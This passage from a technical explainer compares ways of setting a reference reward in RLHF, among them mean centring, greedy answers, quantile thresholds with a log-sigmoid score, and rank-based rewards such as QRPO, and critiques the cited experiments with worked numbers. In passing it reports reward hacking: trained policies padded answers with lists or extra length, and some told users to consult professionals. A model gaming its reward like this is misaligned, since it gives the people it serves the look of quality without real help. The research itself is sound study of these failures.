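They then compared policies trained with one, three and five references per prompt against a policy trained with ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. When its two verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted instead. The table gives the net win margin, the percentage of prompts on which the contrastive policy won minus the percentage on which it lost.

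| Task | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Harmlessness | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Summaries | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that with one sample, sampling noise cancels out the improvement on helpfulness and summaries, and that three samples are enough for a noticeable gain. On harmlessness, however, one sample did better than three.

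Each task was evaluated on only about 100 prompts, which gives a net margin a standard error of about 9 points. If the evaluations were independent, the rise from 2.9 to 18.5 would be about 1.3 standard errors of the difference and the rise from 3 to 28 about 1.9, so chance could plausibly explain the first and perhaps the second. Using the same prompts each time would make the comparison somewhat more precise. The reported figures also have inconsistencies. The win, tie and loss rates behind the 28-point margin add up to 103 percent, and the main comparison gives a helpfulness margin of 23 points instead of 18.5.

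They also used UltraRM-13B, a public reward model that played no part in the training, to compare the policies on more prompts. By its scores, the contrastive policy beat PPO on this percentage of prompts:

| Dataset | Prompts | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 54.4 |
| Summaries | 200 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 500 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 |

Extra samples help much less here. On summaries, the policy with one reference already won three quarters of the comparisons, but GPT-4 and people judged it only 3 points ahead of PPO, so it is hard to tell from this experiment whether one sample is too few.

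### Why centring helped at all

Subtracting the reference score does not by itself change which policy is best, so the accompanying rescaling is a strong candidate for explaining the gains over PPO. Shen and colleagues rescale because they found that subtraction alone acts much like a lower learning rate.

Let m be the starting model's average reward over all prompts and g the policy's average gain over it. The multiplier, which is the average raw reward divided by the average centred reward, is then

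(m + g) / g = 1 + m/g.

In the two-prompt example, m is the average of 3 and −1, which is 1. When the policy has gained 0.1 on average, the multiplier is 11. By the time it produces the outputs with rewards of 4 and −0.5, the average gain is 0.75 and the multiplier is 2.3. Beta was 0.05 in these experiments, so dividing it by the multiplier gives an effective beta of about 0.005 early on and 0.02 later. Training would therefore start with a very weak KL penalty that strengthens as the policy improves, whereas ordinary PPO keeps the penalty fixed.

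The multiplier also brings back the prompt offset that centring removed. Adding 10 to every reward for prompt B raises m from 1 to 6, and with the same gain of 0.75 the multiplier rises from 2.3 to 9. Subtracting 10 instead makes the multiplier −4.3, which would train the policy to get worse. If the reward model's average is clearly positive, the multiplier stays positive, but the strength of training still depends on an arbitrary constant. Dividing by the standard deviation of the centred rewards would avoid this dependence, though it resembles the step that Shen and colleagues dropped.

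Their own explanation is that the method penalises uncertainty. In a simplified setting where every reward is 0 or 1, they derive a formula for the average centred reward on a prompt. This average shrinks when the reward model makes more mistakes on that prompt, but it may shrink without changing which responses training favours. They also take the formula to mean that the method gives less weight to difficult prompts, yet in their experiments it tended to help most on prompts where the starting model's average reward was low.

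Noise early in training is a better explanation for that last result. A critic that hasn't yet learned to tell the two prompts apart might predict a reward of 1 for both. Nearly every answer about Australia then beats the prediction, and nearly every limerick falls short of it, including the good ones. The simplified noise formula gives a gradient noise of 4.25 on prompt B. Even one stored reference, though noisy, reduces this to 0.5 when the critic predicts zero for the centred reward, and five references reduce it to 0.3.

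A real critic starts with more information than this. Shen and colleagues initialise theirs from the reward model, which can already roughly predict the rewards for each prompt. The noise reduction would also matter less in a long training run, which is consistent with the finding by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues that centring alone made no difference after 20,000 steps. Running PPO on raw rewards with the same changing multiplier would separate the effect of the scale from that of the centring.

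### Ten references or one

Preference as Reward, the method of Fu and colleagues, averages after applying the sigmoid and uses ten references per prompt by default. The starting model generates these references while the training program assembles each batch, so each prompt requires eleven generated responses instead of the two required with one reference.

Fu and colleagues varied the number of references from one to ten. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. The reward curves were similar for every number of references, and so were the win-rate curves. Applying a sigmoid to the raw reward, with no reference, did much worse than the version with one reference. They conclude that centring matters but that a single reference response is enough.

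They report these results only as curves, measured on 256 test prompts. At a win rate of 70 percent, the standard error is about 3 points, so using ten references could have a modest benefit that isn't visible in the curves. The curves seem to rule out a loss as large as the one Shen and colleagues saw with one sample on summaries.

The sigmoid probably explains only part of the disagreement. It limits the error from a very unusual reference, while the contrastive reward includes that error in full. But for ordinary references, the sigmoid shrinks the error and the improvement in similar proportion, so the ratio of noise to signal hardly changes.

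The spread of the references may have differed too. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model choose unlikely words more often, which usually makes its responses more varied. Shen and colleagues sampled from Llama at a temperature of 1.2 during reinforcement learning and suggest adjusting the temperature to get more diverse references. Fu and colleagues used 0.9 for their policy. If both groups also used these temperatures for their references, a single reference was a less reliable guide to the average in the Llama experiments than in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

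The two experiments also compared their policies with different opponents. Fu and colleagues used the starting model, which all the successful policies beat comfortably. Two policies can have nearly equal win rates against a weak opponent even when one would usually beat the other. Shen and colleagues used a trained PPO policy, which is harder to beat and perhaps makes the test more sensitive, but they had human judgments for fewer prompts.

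The small evaluation sets are the simplest explanation, and the UltraRM scores support it. By those scores, going from one reference to five added 5 points on HH-RLHF, 6 on summaries and less than 1 on safety, which is compatible with Fu and colleagues' similar curves. One reference is probably enough for a single pass of training with a critic and a sigmoid. Three to five stored references are still worth having when training repeats prompts or uses no critic, since the developer generates them only once. Comparing individual scores across prompts requires more references because the errors don't average out. Even with five, the two outputs in the example are ranked in the wrong order about one time in six.

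### The greedy answer

A developer can avoid sampling noise by using the starting model's greedy answer as the reference. The model writes this answer by choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at every step, so each prompt has only one greedy answer. But the reward of that answer may differ from the average reward of sampled answers, and generating it again can't reveal or reduce the difference.

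The idea comes from image captioning, where *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) subtracts the score of the model's greedy caption from the score of a sampled one. The model therefore learns to produce captions that score higher than those it would write in normal use. The greedy caption comes from the current model, so it changes during training, unlike a stored answer from a frozen starting model.

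Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, compared the greedy caption with sampled captions as the baseline. Luo measured results with CIDEr, which scores a caption by its overlap with captions written by people. One captioning model reached 122.7 with the greedy caption, 122.1 with one separately sampled caption and 123.9 with the average of four other samples. Luo argues that one sample is too noisy, while the greedy caption may be biased but is more stable. The gap between these two is small, and a few of the other measures slightly favour the single sample. The advantage of the average is better established, since it raised CIDEr on all four model designs that Luo tried and, in a longer training setup, in all five repeated runs, by 0.6 points on average. The gradients also varied less with the average than with the greedy caption.

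For language models, the bias can go in either direction. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) found that greedy answers beat the average of sampled answers on most benchmarks, but sampled answers had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended instructions. A greedy reference may therefore be stricter than the sampled average on factual questions and more lenient on creative requests.

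If that happened in the example, the greedy answer about Australia might have a reward of 4, one standard deviation above its mean, and the greedy limerick a reward of −1.5, one standard deviation below its mean. The new outputs would then have centred rewards of 0 and 1, instead of 1 and 0.5, and the limerick would wrongly score higher. A bias that was the same on every prompt would do less harm, since it would shift all centred rewards equally and preserve their order.

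The more the rewards for a prompt vary, the further the greedy answer's reward can be from the mean before sampling becomes the better choice. On prompt A, where the mean is 3, the greedy answer beats a typical single sample if its reward is within 1 point of the mean, but it has to be within 0.45 to match an average of five samples. On prompt B, the limits are 0.5 and 0.22. Checking this takes several samples per prompt, so a developer would check a small set of prompts from each category before using greedy references for the rest.

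## A chosen quantile of many samples

The average of a few samples and the greedy answer both represent what the starting model usually writes, so a policy can beat them and still be mediocre. A developer who wants a stricter reference can draw many samples from the starting model for each prompt and set the reference reward at a high quantile of their rewards. For example, 85 percent of the samples have rewards below the 85th percentile.

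Wang and colleagues introduced this reference together with the log score, log sigmoid(d). Their derivation of the score explains what the reference is for.

### Deriving the log score

Any increasing function of the reward ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order. The ranking alone therefore gives no reason to train on the reward itself rather than on some transformation of it. Wang and colleagues settle the choice by first stating what training should achieve. They suppose that each response is either good or not good, and they want a policy that writes what the starting model would write if it wrote only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is

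p(y | x, good) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × p(good | x, y).

Each response's new probability is its probability under the starting model times its chance of being good, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Raising the chance of being good to the power 1/β controls how strongly training favours good responses.

Training with a KL penalty on some reward u(x, y) leads to a policy proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(u(x, y)/β). This policy equals the target if exp(u) is the chance that the response is good, so the right reward is

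u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y).

It remains to say what "good" means. If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad, a reward model could learn that probability directly, and no reference would be necessary. Comparisons don't fix an absolute level, so Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance of this as sigmoid(r − r_ref), and the reward becomes

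u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The score uses a logarithm because the KL penalty exponentiates the reward to produce a probability ratio. Training on the win probability without the logarithm, as Preference as Reward does, leads to a different target. The win probability lies between 0 and 1, so with β equal to 1, training can raise the odds of one response relative to another by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The log score has no lower limit, so training can make a response arbitrarily unlikely as its chance of being good approaches zero.

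The reference reward acts as a soft threshold for "good enough". A response at the threshold counts as good half the time, because people would prefer it to the reference half the time. On prompt A, the question about Australia's capital, only 15 percent of the starting model's answers score above the 85th percentile, yet a randomly chosen answer has about a 29 percent chance of counting as good. On prompt B, the limerick, where the rewards are closer together, the chance is about 38 percent.

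### A threshold too low or too high

To see what the threshold does, suppose that the starting model can give only three answers to prompt A, with rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Probabilities of 12.5, 75 and 12.5 percent keep the mean at 3 and the standard deviation at 1. With β equal to 1, the best policies are:

| Training reward | Answer with reward 5 | Answer with reward 3 | Answer with reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
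| None (starting model) | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Log score, reference reward 0 | 13% | 77% | 10% |
| Log score, reference reward 4 | 31% | 67% | 2% |
| Log score, reference reward 8 | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| Raw reward | 55% | 44% | 1% |

With a reference reward of 0, all three answers probably count as good, so training changes little. With a weaker KL penalty (β = 0.1), the worst answer's share drops to 1 percent, but the best answer's share rises only to 20 percent, because the score barely distinguishes the best answer from the middling one. A reference reward of 8 gives nearly the same policy as the raw reward, because the log score is almost linear below its threshold. A reference reward of 4 nearly eliminates the worst answer and more than doubles the share of the best.

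Wang and colleagues recommend a threshold that represents a good response, that the model can reach, and at which the reward model's predictions are still meaningful. They found that the 85th percentile is a good default. The starting model exceeds it about once in seven attempts, so a group of eight samples has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one such response, compared with 34 percent at the 95th percentile.

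Their last condition limits how high the threshold can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much real improvement a reward model can support. They used a large model to stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. The improvement grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence from the starting model or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Doubling the improvement that the data can support would therefore mean raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly the fourth power. If the threshold is far above what the reward model can judge, only the KL penalty restrains the policy.

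Wrong answers can also get high rewards. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports reward scores for 10,000 responses to each problem, over 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses had higher rewards on average, but the rewards of incorrect responses often varied more. Suppose half of the responses are correct, with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other half are wrong, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. If both groups follow a normal curve, raising the threshold above the median increases the share of wrong answers among the responses that exceed it, from 37 percent at the median to 51 percent at the 85th percentile and 72 percent at the 95th.

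Even with a perfect reward model, a response chosen by quantile is good only relative to the starting model's other responses. If the starting model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital in nineteen of twenty answers, the answer at the 85th percentile is probably well written but still names Sydney.

### Estimating the quantile

Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They then trained two models to predict these two numbers from the prompt. Assuming that the rewards for each prompt follow a normal (Gaussian) curve, they estimated a quantile as

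predicted mean + s × predicted standard deviation,

where s is 0 for the median, about 0.7 for the 75th percentile and about 1.04 for the 85th.

With these two models, a developer can move the threshold by changing s, and can set a threshold for a prompt that has no samples. The models also pool information across similar prompts, which should smooth out some of the sampling noise. But they add prediction errors, and Wang and colleagues don't report how large these are.

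A simpler method is to sort the sampled rewards and read off the quantile. With n samples, the standard error of this estimate is approximately

sqrt(q(1 − q)/n) / f,

where q is the quantile as a fraction, such as 0.85, and f is the density of the rewards at that quantile. The square root is the typical error in the share of samples below the true quantile. Dividing by the density converts this share into reward. Where rewards are sparse, a small error in the share moves the cut-off a long way, which makes high quantiles harder to estimate.

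If the rewards are normally distributed, a curve fitted to the same samples has a smaller error. The variance of mean + s × standard deviation is about (1 + s²/2)/n, in units of the rewards' variance. For 64 samples, the standard errors in standard deviations are:

| Percentile | Read from the sorted rewards | From a fitted normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 75th | 0.17 | 0.14 |
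| 85th | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 95th | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Fitting a curve gives a more precise estimate of the 85th percentile than reading it from the sorted rewards, because the fit uses all 64 rewards and the other method depends on those near the cut-off. Only about ten of the 64 lie above the 85th percentile. Reading that percentile from 64 sorted rewards is about as precise as estimating the mean from 27 rewards.

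This precision is enough for training. At the 85th percentile, an error of 0.19 standard deviations is 0.19 points on prompt A and 0.10 points on prompt B. For a response at the threshold, the slope of the log score is 0.5, and an error of 0.19 points moves it only to 0.45 or 0.55. Estimating the mean from a single sample gives a typical error of 1 point on prompt A, which can move the slope at the mean to 0.27 or 0.73.

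### When the rewards are not normal

A larger risk is that the rewards aren't normally distributed. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, treats rewards for one prompt as approximately normal, but notes that some prompts have skewed rewards or low outliers that distort the estimated mean and spread.

Suppose that a tenth of the answers to prompt A name Sydney and have a mean reward of −2, while the rest have a mean of 3. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The true 85th percentile is 3.97. The Sydney answers lower the overall mean to 2.5 but raise the standard deviation to 1.8, so the fitted curve puts the 85th percentile at 4.37. About 8 percent of the answers exceed that value, so it is actually the 92nd percentile. Taking more samples wouldn't reduce this error of 0.40, which is about twice the sampling error of the sorted-reward estimate in the original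 example.

The fit can also set the threshold too low. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that rewards for a single prompt consistently formed two clusters, each close to a normal curve, with all three reward models it used. One of its plots shows 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems. The paper suggests that Bradley–Terry training causes the clusters by pushing preferred and rejected responses apart. If three quarters of the rewards cluster around 0 and a quarter around 4, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the true 85th percentile is 3.87. A single normal curve puts it at 2.87, in the nearly empty gap between the clusters, so almost every response in the upper cluster exceeds the threshold. That might be acceptable if the clusters separate right answers from wrong ones, but the developer would believe the threshold was the 85th percentile when it was about the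 75th.

Outliers also make the fit noisier. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that the large-sample error of an estimated variance depends on the fourth moment of the rewards, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. The fitted curve's advantage in the table therefore disappears when extreme rewards are common enough.

A compromise is to fit a curve only to the highest rewards. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, plotted 5,000 rewards for each of two partial solutions to a competition maths problem. Most of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They therefore estimate the curve's mean and spread from the top rewards alone, so that bad answers can't affect the fit. They use the curve to predict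 the highest reward among a large number of samples, where some extrapolation is unavoidable. For an 85th percentile with 64 samples, the tail contains only about ten rewards, and sorting them is simpler. Sorting loses little precision even when the rewards are normally distributed, and it doesn't assume any particular distribution.

Both methods need rewards that vary continuously. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the 85th percentile is 0 when the starting model succeeds at most 15 percent of the time, and 1 otherwise. With 64 samples and a true success rate near 15 percent, the measured rate has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so whether the reference is 0 or 1 can depend on chance. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) deliberately uses a quantile that jumps in this way as the baseline for the current policy's samples, to separate hard prompts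 from easy ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that with such a baseline, the model learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones.

### The two prompts at the 85th percentile

The starting model's rewards have means of 3 and −1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. If they are normally distributed, the new outputs score as follows:

| | 85th percentile | Reward of the new output | Centred reward | Win probability | Log score |
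|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4.04 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| Prompt B | −0.48 | −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

With the mean as the reference, the answer about Australia scored 1 and the other output scored 0.5. Now the two are nearly tied, because each is one standard deviation above its mean, at the 84th percentile of what the starting model writes. The remaining gap of 0.02 is far smaller than the error of about 0.21 in estimating it from 64 samples, so either output is almost equally likely to score higher.

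The tie is right if equally good means equally rare for the starting model, but equally rare responses get similar centred rewards only near the threshold. Two standard deviations above the mean, an answer about Australia has a centred reward of 0.96 and a limerick has 0.48. At the mean, they have −1.04 and −0.52. With a quantile reference, therefore, only a centred reward of zero means the same thing on every prompt.

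### Training on one property

Wang and colleagues tested the log score on 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model and the other half for reinforcement learning. They set the reference at the 85th percentile for helpfulness and used a canned refusal for harmlessness. For each reward, they trained policies with several values of beta so they could compare the log score with the raw reward at similar distances from the starting model.

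Two evaluators judged the results. The first was a much larger reward model not used in training. A response won if its reward exceeded the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The second was a larger version of PaLM 2, which compared each response with a random one from the starting model, eight times in each order. According to both evaluators, policies trained on the log score won more often than policies trained on the raw reward at every KL distance.

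The first evaluator's test for helpfulness resembles the training objective, since both depend on whether a response beats the 85th percentile. The evaluator also learned from the same preference data as the reward model, so the two may share some errors. But Wang and colleagues got consistent results with other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 comparison uses neither a percentile nor a reward model.

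The spread of the rewards also changed as the derivation suggests. At similar KL distances, the policy trained on the log score produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards. The drop in very low rewards means that training didn't neglect the prompts on which the policy did badly, and the drop in very high ones suggests less reward hacking. Wang and colleagues also looked for reward hacking directly. Policies trained on raw helpfulness rewards increasingly formatted their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness rewards often told users to consult a therapist, a lawyer or another professional. Both patterns were much less common with the log score.

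These experiments show that a curve with a sensible threshold can beat the raw reward, but not that the 85th percentile is the best threshold, because Wang and colleagues don't report runs that change only the percentile. Centring alone made no difference in their ablation, so the benefit depends on combining the threshold with the curve.

### References instead of weights

Developers often want responses that are good in several ways. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes the standard approach under GRPO as adding the separate rewards with fixed weights. The definition of "good" leads to a different sum. If a response should be both helpful enough and harmless enough, the reward should be the logarithm of the chance that it is both. When the two judgements are independent, this chance is the product of the separate chances, and its logarithm is

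log sigmoid(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log sigmoid(r₂ − r₂,ref),

where 1 stands for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness.

This formula has no weights. Multiplying the helpfulness term by 2 would mean requiring the response to pass the same helpfulness test twice, judged independently each time. Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for such weights and adjust the references instead.

Raising the reference for a property acts like raising its weight, because it increases the slope of the log score. Suppose a response is at the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rewards for each have a standard deviation of 1. If both references are also at the median, both slopes are 0.5 and the two properties count equally. Moving the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile puts the response 0.67 points below it and raises the helpfulness slope to 0.66. A small gain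 in helpfulness is then worth 1.3 times as much as an equal gain in harmlessness, as it would be in a weighted sum with weights of 0.57 and 0.43.

Unlike a fixed weight, this exchange rate changes with the response. If the response rises to 2 points above the helpfulness reference but stays at the harmlessness reference, the equivalent weight on helpfulness drops to 0.19, so training puts more weight on harmlessness.

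Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to choose their references. They first tried weighted sums of the raw rewards, with helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9. For best-of-k sampling, which draws k responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward, equal weights worked best, so they set both references at the median. For reinforcement learning, a helpfulness weight of 0.6 worked best, so they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. Both percentiles are lower than the 85th, which they used for helpfulness alone. They argue that satisfying two properties at once is harder, so the policy is less likely to saturate the score early. They say their choices are probably not optimal.

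Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The sum of log scores did better than the best weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-k with k up to 191. Best-of-k doesn't update a model, so easier optimisation can't explain the gain there. They attribute that gain, and the one at small KL distances in reinforcement learning, mainly to requiring a response to be good on both properties. At large KL distances, the gap widened sharply as policies trained on raw rewards began to hack them. The log-score policies also had more balanced rewards, while the weighted sums often produced a high reward on one property and a low one on the other.

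The derivation requires the judgements to be independent only for a given prompt and response, so helpful responses can be more or less harmful than others on average. But even judgements of the same response can be dependent. In the extreme case, both reward models measure the same thing, and a single judgement determines whether the response is good on both. The chance of that is then sigmoid(d), but the formula gives its square, which has the same effect as halving beta.

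Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem in weighted sums of normalised rewards. When rewards are correlated, the sum counts their shared variation once for each reward that contains it. Their method removes the correlation before adding, but in a maths task with two nearly identical rewards, training with it reduced the one with the smaller weight. If two reward models largely agree, a developer may do better to drop one.

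### One threshold for all prompts

A quantile reference requires a separate threshold for each prompt. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single threshold for all prompts, chosen by trial and error. The score grows logarithmically above the threshold and falls in a straight line below it, with an adjustable slope. This draws on the economic idea that an additional loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty.

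The small model Gemma 2B was trained on the sum of a raw helpfulness reward and a transformed harmlessness reward. The best settings had a threshold of 0 and a slope of 2 below it. A larger Gemma model compared this policy with one trained on the sum of the two raw rewards. Excluding ties, it rated the new policy more harmless in 75 percent of comparisons and more helpful in 52 percent. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

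The flattening above the threshold contributed little. Without it, the preference rate, which counts a tie as half a win, fell from 61 to 57 percent on harmlessness and rose from 52 to 59 percent on helpfulness. Reducing the slope below the threshold from 2 to 1 had a much larger effect. The helpfulness rate fell to 27 percent because the policy began to dodge questions. The comparison policy weighted both properties equally, whereas a slope of 2 doubles the weight of harmlessness whenever the harmlessness reward is below 0. A better fixed weight might therefore also produce some of the gain, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues didn't test one.

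They consider an empirically chosen threshold more principled and scalable than one that depends on the prompt. It takes less compute, but it brings back the prompt offset. In the two-prompt example, a threshold of 0 is three standard deviations below the mean on prompt A, where almost every answer about Australia would exceed it, and two above the mean on prompt B, where only about 2 percent of the limericks would. The good results suggest that the harmlessness reward model's offsets varied little enough for a fixed threshold to work on that dataset.

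### Comparison with Preference as Reward

In their main comparison, Fu and colleagues also trained a policy on the log score at the 85th percentile, using the same starting model and prompts as for Preference as Reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, and also on MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10 in two-turn conversations.

| | Starting model | Log score, 85th percentile | Preference as Reward |
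|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 50% | 47.6% | 70.8% |
| Plain win rate | 50% | 53.8% | 75.4% |
| Average answer length | 899 | 1,556 | 1,207 |
| MT-Bench score | 4.56 | 4.82 | 5.06 |

The log score still did far better than the raw reward, whose policy almost never won. This part of the result matches what Wang and colleagues found. But the policy trained with the log score gave answers 73 percent longer than the starting model's, and after adjusting for length, they no longer won more often than they lost. During training, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, which Fu and colleagues interpret as reward hacking.

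The two methods differ in more than the reference. The first computes the 85th percentile from the mean and variance of the sampled rewards and takes the log of one win probability. Preference as Reward averages ten win probabilities, one per sampled response, without taking a log. The benchmark comparison doesn't include the sigmoid with the 85th percentile or the log score with ordinary samples, and a fair test of the reference would need both.

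The table shows why the two changes are hard to separate. It gives the slope of each combination on prompt A, using the mean reward of 3 in place of the ten samples. The first column is for an output with the mean reward, as at the start of training, and the second is for an output three standard deviations above the mean.

| Reference and curve | Slope at a reward of 3 | Slope at a reward of 6 |
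|---|---|---|
| Mean, sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mean, log sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 85th percentile, sigmoid | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 85th percentile, log sigmoid | 0.74 | 0.12 |

At the start of training, the gradient of the log score with the 85th-percentile reference is about three times that of the sigmoid score with the mean reference, and most of the difference comes from the logarithm. At a reward of 6, it is still almost three times as large, but nearly all of the difference comes from the higher reference. Either the logarithm or the higher reference could have caused the reward hacking, depending on when the hacking began.

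The strength of the KL penalty also matters, because with the same beta, a reward that pushes three times as hard moves the policy further from the starting model. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by trying several values of beta for each reward and comparing policies at similar KL distances. Fu and colleagues compared single checkpoints after one pass of training, so a larger beta or an earlier stop might have narrowed the gap. Their result is a reason not to replace Preference as Reward with the log score at the same settings, but it is weak evidence about whether the 85th percentile is a worse reference than ordinary samples.

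## Rank among all the samples instead of one cut-off

A quantile reference uses the starting model's samples to find one cut-off, and only responses near that cut-off get comparable scores on different prompts. A developer who has already generated and scored the samples can instead compare an output with all of them and use its rank as the reward. This quantile reward is the share of starting-model responses to the same prompt that the output equals or beats:

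q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), where y′ is a random response from the starting model.

An output that equals or beats 21 of 25 samples has an estimated quantile reward of 0.84.

### Why ranks line up across prompts

If rewards vary continuously, two responses almost never tie. A random response from the starting model then has a rank of at most 0.3 when its reward is in the lowest 30 percent of that model's rewards, which happens with probability 0.3. The same holds for any other number between 0 and 1. The starting model's ranks are therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1 (a uniform distribution) on every prompt, however its rewards are distributed.

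Subtracting the mean lines up the centres of the reward distributions, dividing by the standard deviation also lines up their spreads, and ranking lines up the entire distributions. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call the same quantity the calibrated reward and prove that no strictly increasing transformation of the rewards can change it. They also show that real reward models need a correction like this. For ten prompts, they plotted the rewards of 100 starting-model responses against their ranks, and the relation differed from prompt to prompt.

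On the question about Australia's capital (prompt A) and the limerick (prompt B), normally distributed rewards give the new outputs and two better ones these scores:

| | Reward | Reward minus mean | Reward minus 85th percentile | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, new output | 4 | 1 | −0.04 | 0.84 |
| Prompt B, new output | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| Prompt A, better output | 5 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
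| Prompt B, better output | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Unlike the 85th percentile, ranks also make the better outputs equal.

### What the rank leaves out

A response's rank depends on how many samples it beats, not on by how much. On prompt A, raising the reward from 3 to 4 raises the rank by 0.34, but raising it from 6 to 8 adds only about 0.001. The rank levels off much sooner than the win probability against the mean. At a reward of 6, the rank's slope is 0.004, compared with 0.05 for the win probability.

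Ranking can also exaggerate small differences. Averaging the win probability over many references gives little weight to a tiny lead, because the sigmoid of a number near zero is close to one half, but a rank counts the same lead as a full win. If the rewards for the starting model's answers about Australia had a standard deviation of only 0.01, their ranks would still run from 0 to 1. Training would then push as hard to separate these answers as it does on a prompt where the differences matter, and the model would probably learn the reward model's noise.

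With n samples, the estimated rank moves in steps of 1/n. It is correct on average, and its standard error is sqrt(q(1 − q)/n). For an output whose true rank is 0.84:

| Samples per prompt (n) | Step size | Standard error | Chance of a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 18% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | almost 0% |

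With ten samples per prompt, the two outputs in the example would typically differ by about 0.16, although their true ranks are equal.

The score also can't exceed 1, so once an output beats every sample, the developer can't tell a slight further improvement from a large one. A policy that has improved well beyond the starting model scores 1 on most prompts, and the developer then needs new samples from a better model.

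### An exact normalising constant

Ranks have a mathematical advantage that Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, turned into a training method (QRPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged as

β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

The left side measures how much more likely the best policy is than the starting model to write a given response. If the developer knew the right side, training would be ordinary regression. The developer could take any response with a reward and adjust the policy until the two sides matched. The response could come from an old dataset, so the policy wouldn't need to generate anything during training.

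The obstacle is Z(x), the starting model's average of exp(r/β). When β is small, a few rare responses with very high rewards dominate this average. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and a β of 0.1, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre calculate that a usable estimate would require more than 10⁴⁰ samples per prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of responses, avoids the problem by subtracting one response's equation from the other's. This cancels Z(x), but it also removes any information about how good the pair is as a whole.

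With ranks as the rewards, the average is easy to calculate, because the ranks are uniform:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This constant depends only on beta, so it is the same for every prompt and can be calculated without samples. Training begins from the starting model, where the left side of the equation is zero, so at first it makes a response more likely only if the response's rank exceeds β log Z. This threshold is about 0.77 when beta is 0.1, 0.95 when beta is 0.01 and 0.99 when beta is 0.001. Both outputs in the example have a rank of 0.84, which is above the first threshold and below the other two. The best policy is about twice as likely as the starting model to produce outputs of that rank when beta is 0.1, but almost never produces them when beta is 0.01.

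Because the ranks have the same distribution on every prompt, a given beta also produces the same improvement on every prompt. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy's average rank is 0.90 on both prompts. Training on raw rewards would improve responses to prompt A more than responses to prompt B.

### How many samples the rank needs

With the exact constant, the only remaining sampling noise is in the rank. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre varied the number of reference samples while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Magpie-Air, a dataset of chat prompts with synthetic answers. They ran each setting with three random seeds and measured the trained model's average reward on held-out prompts.

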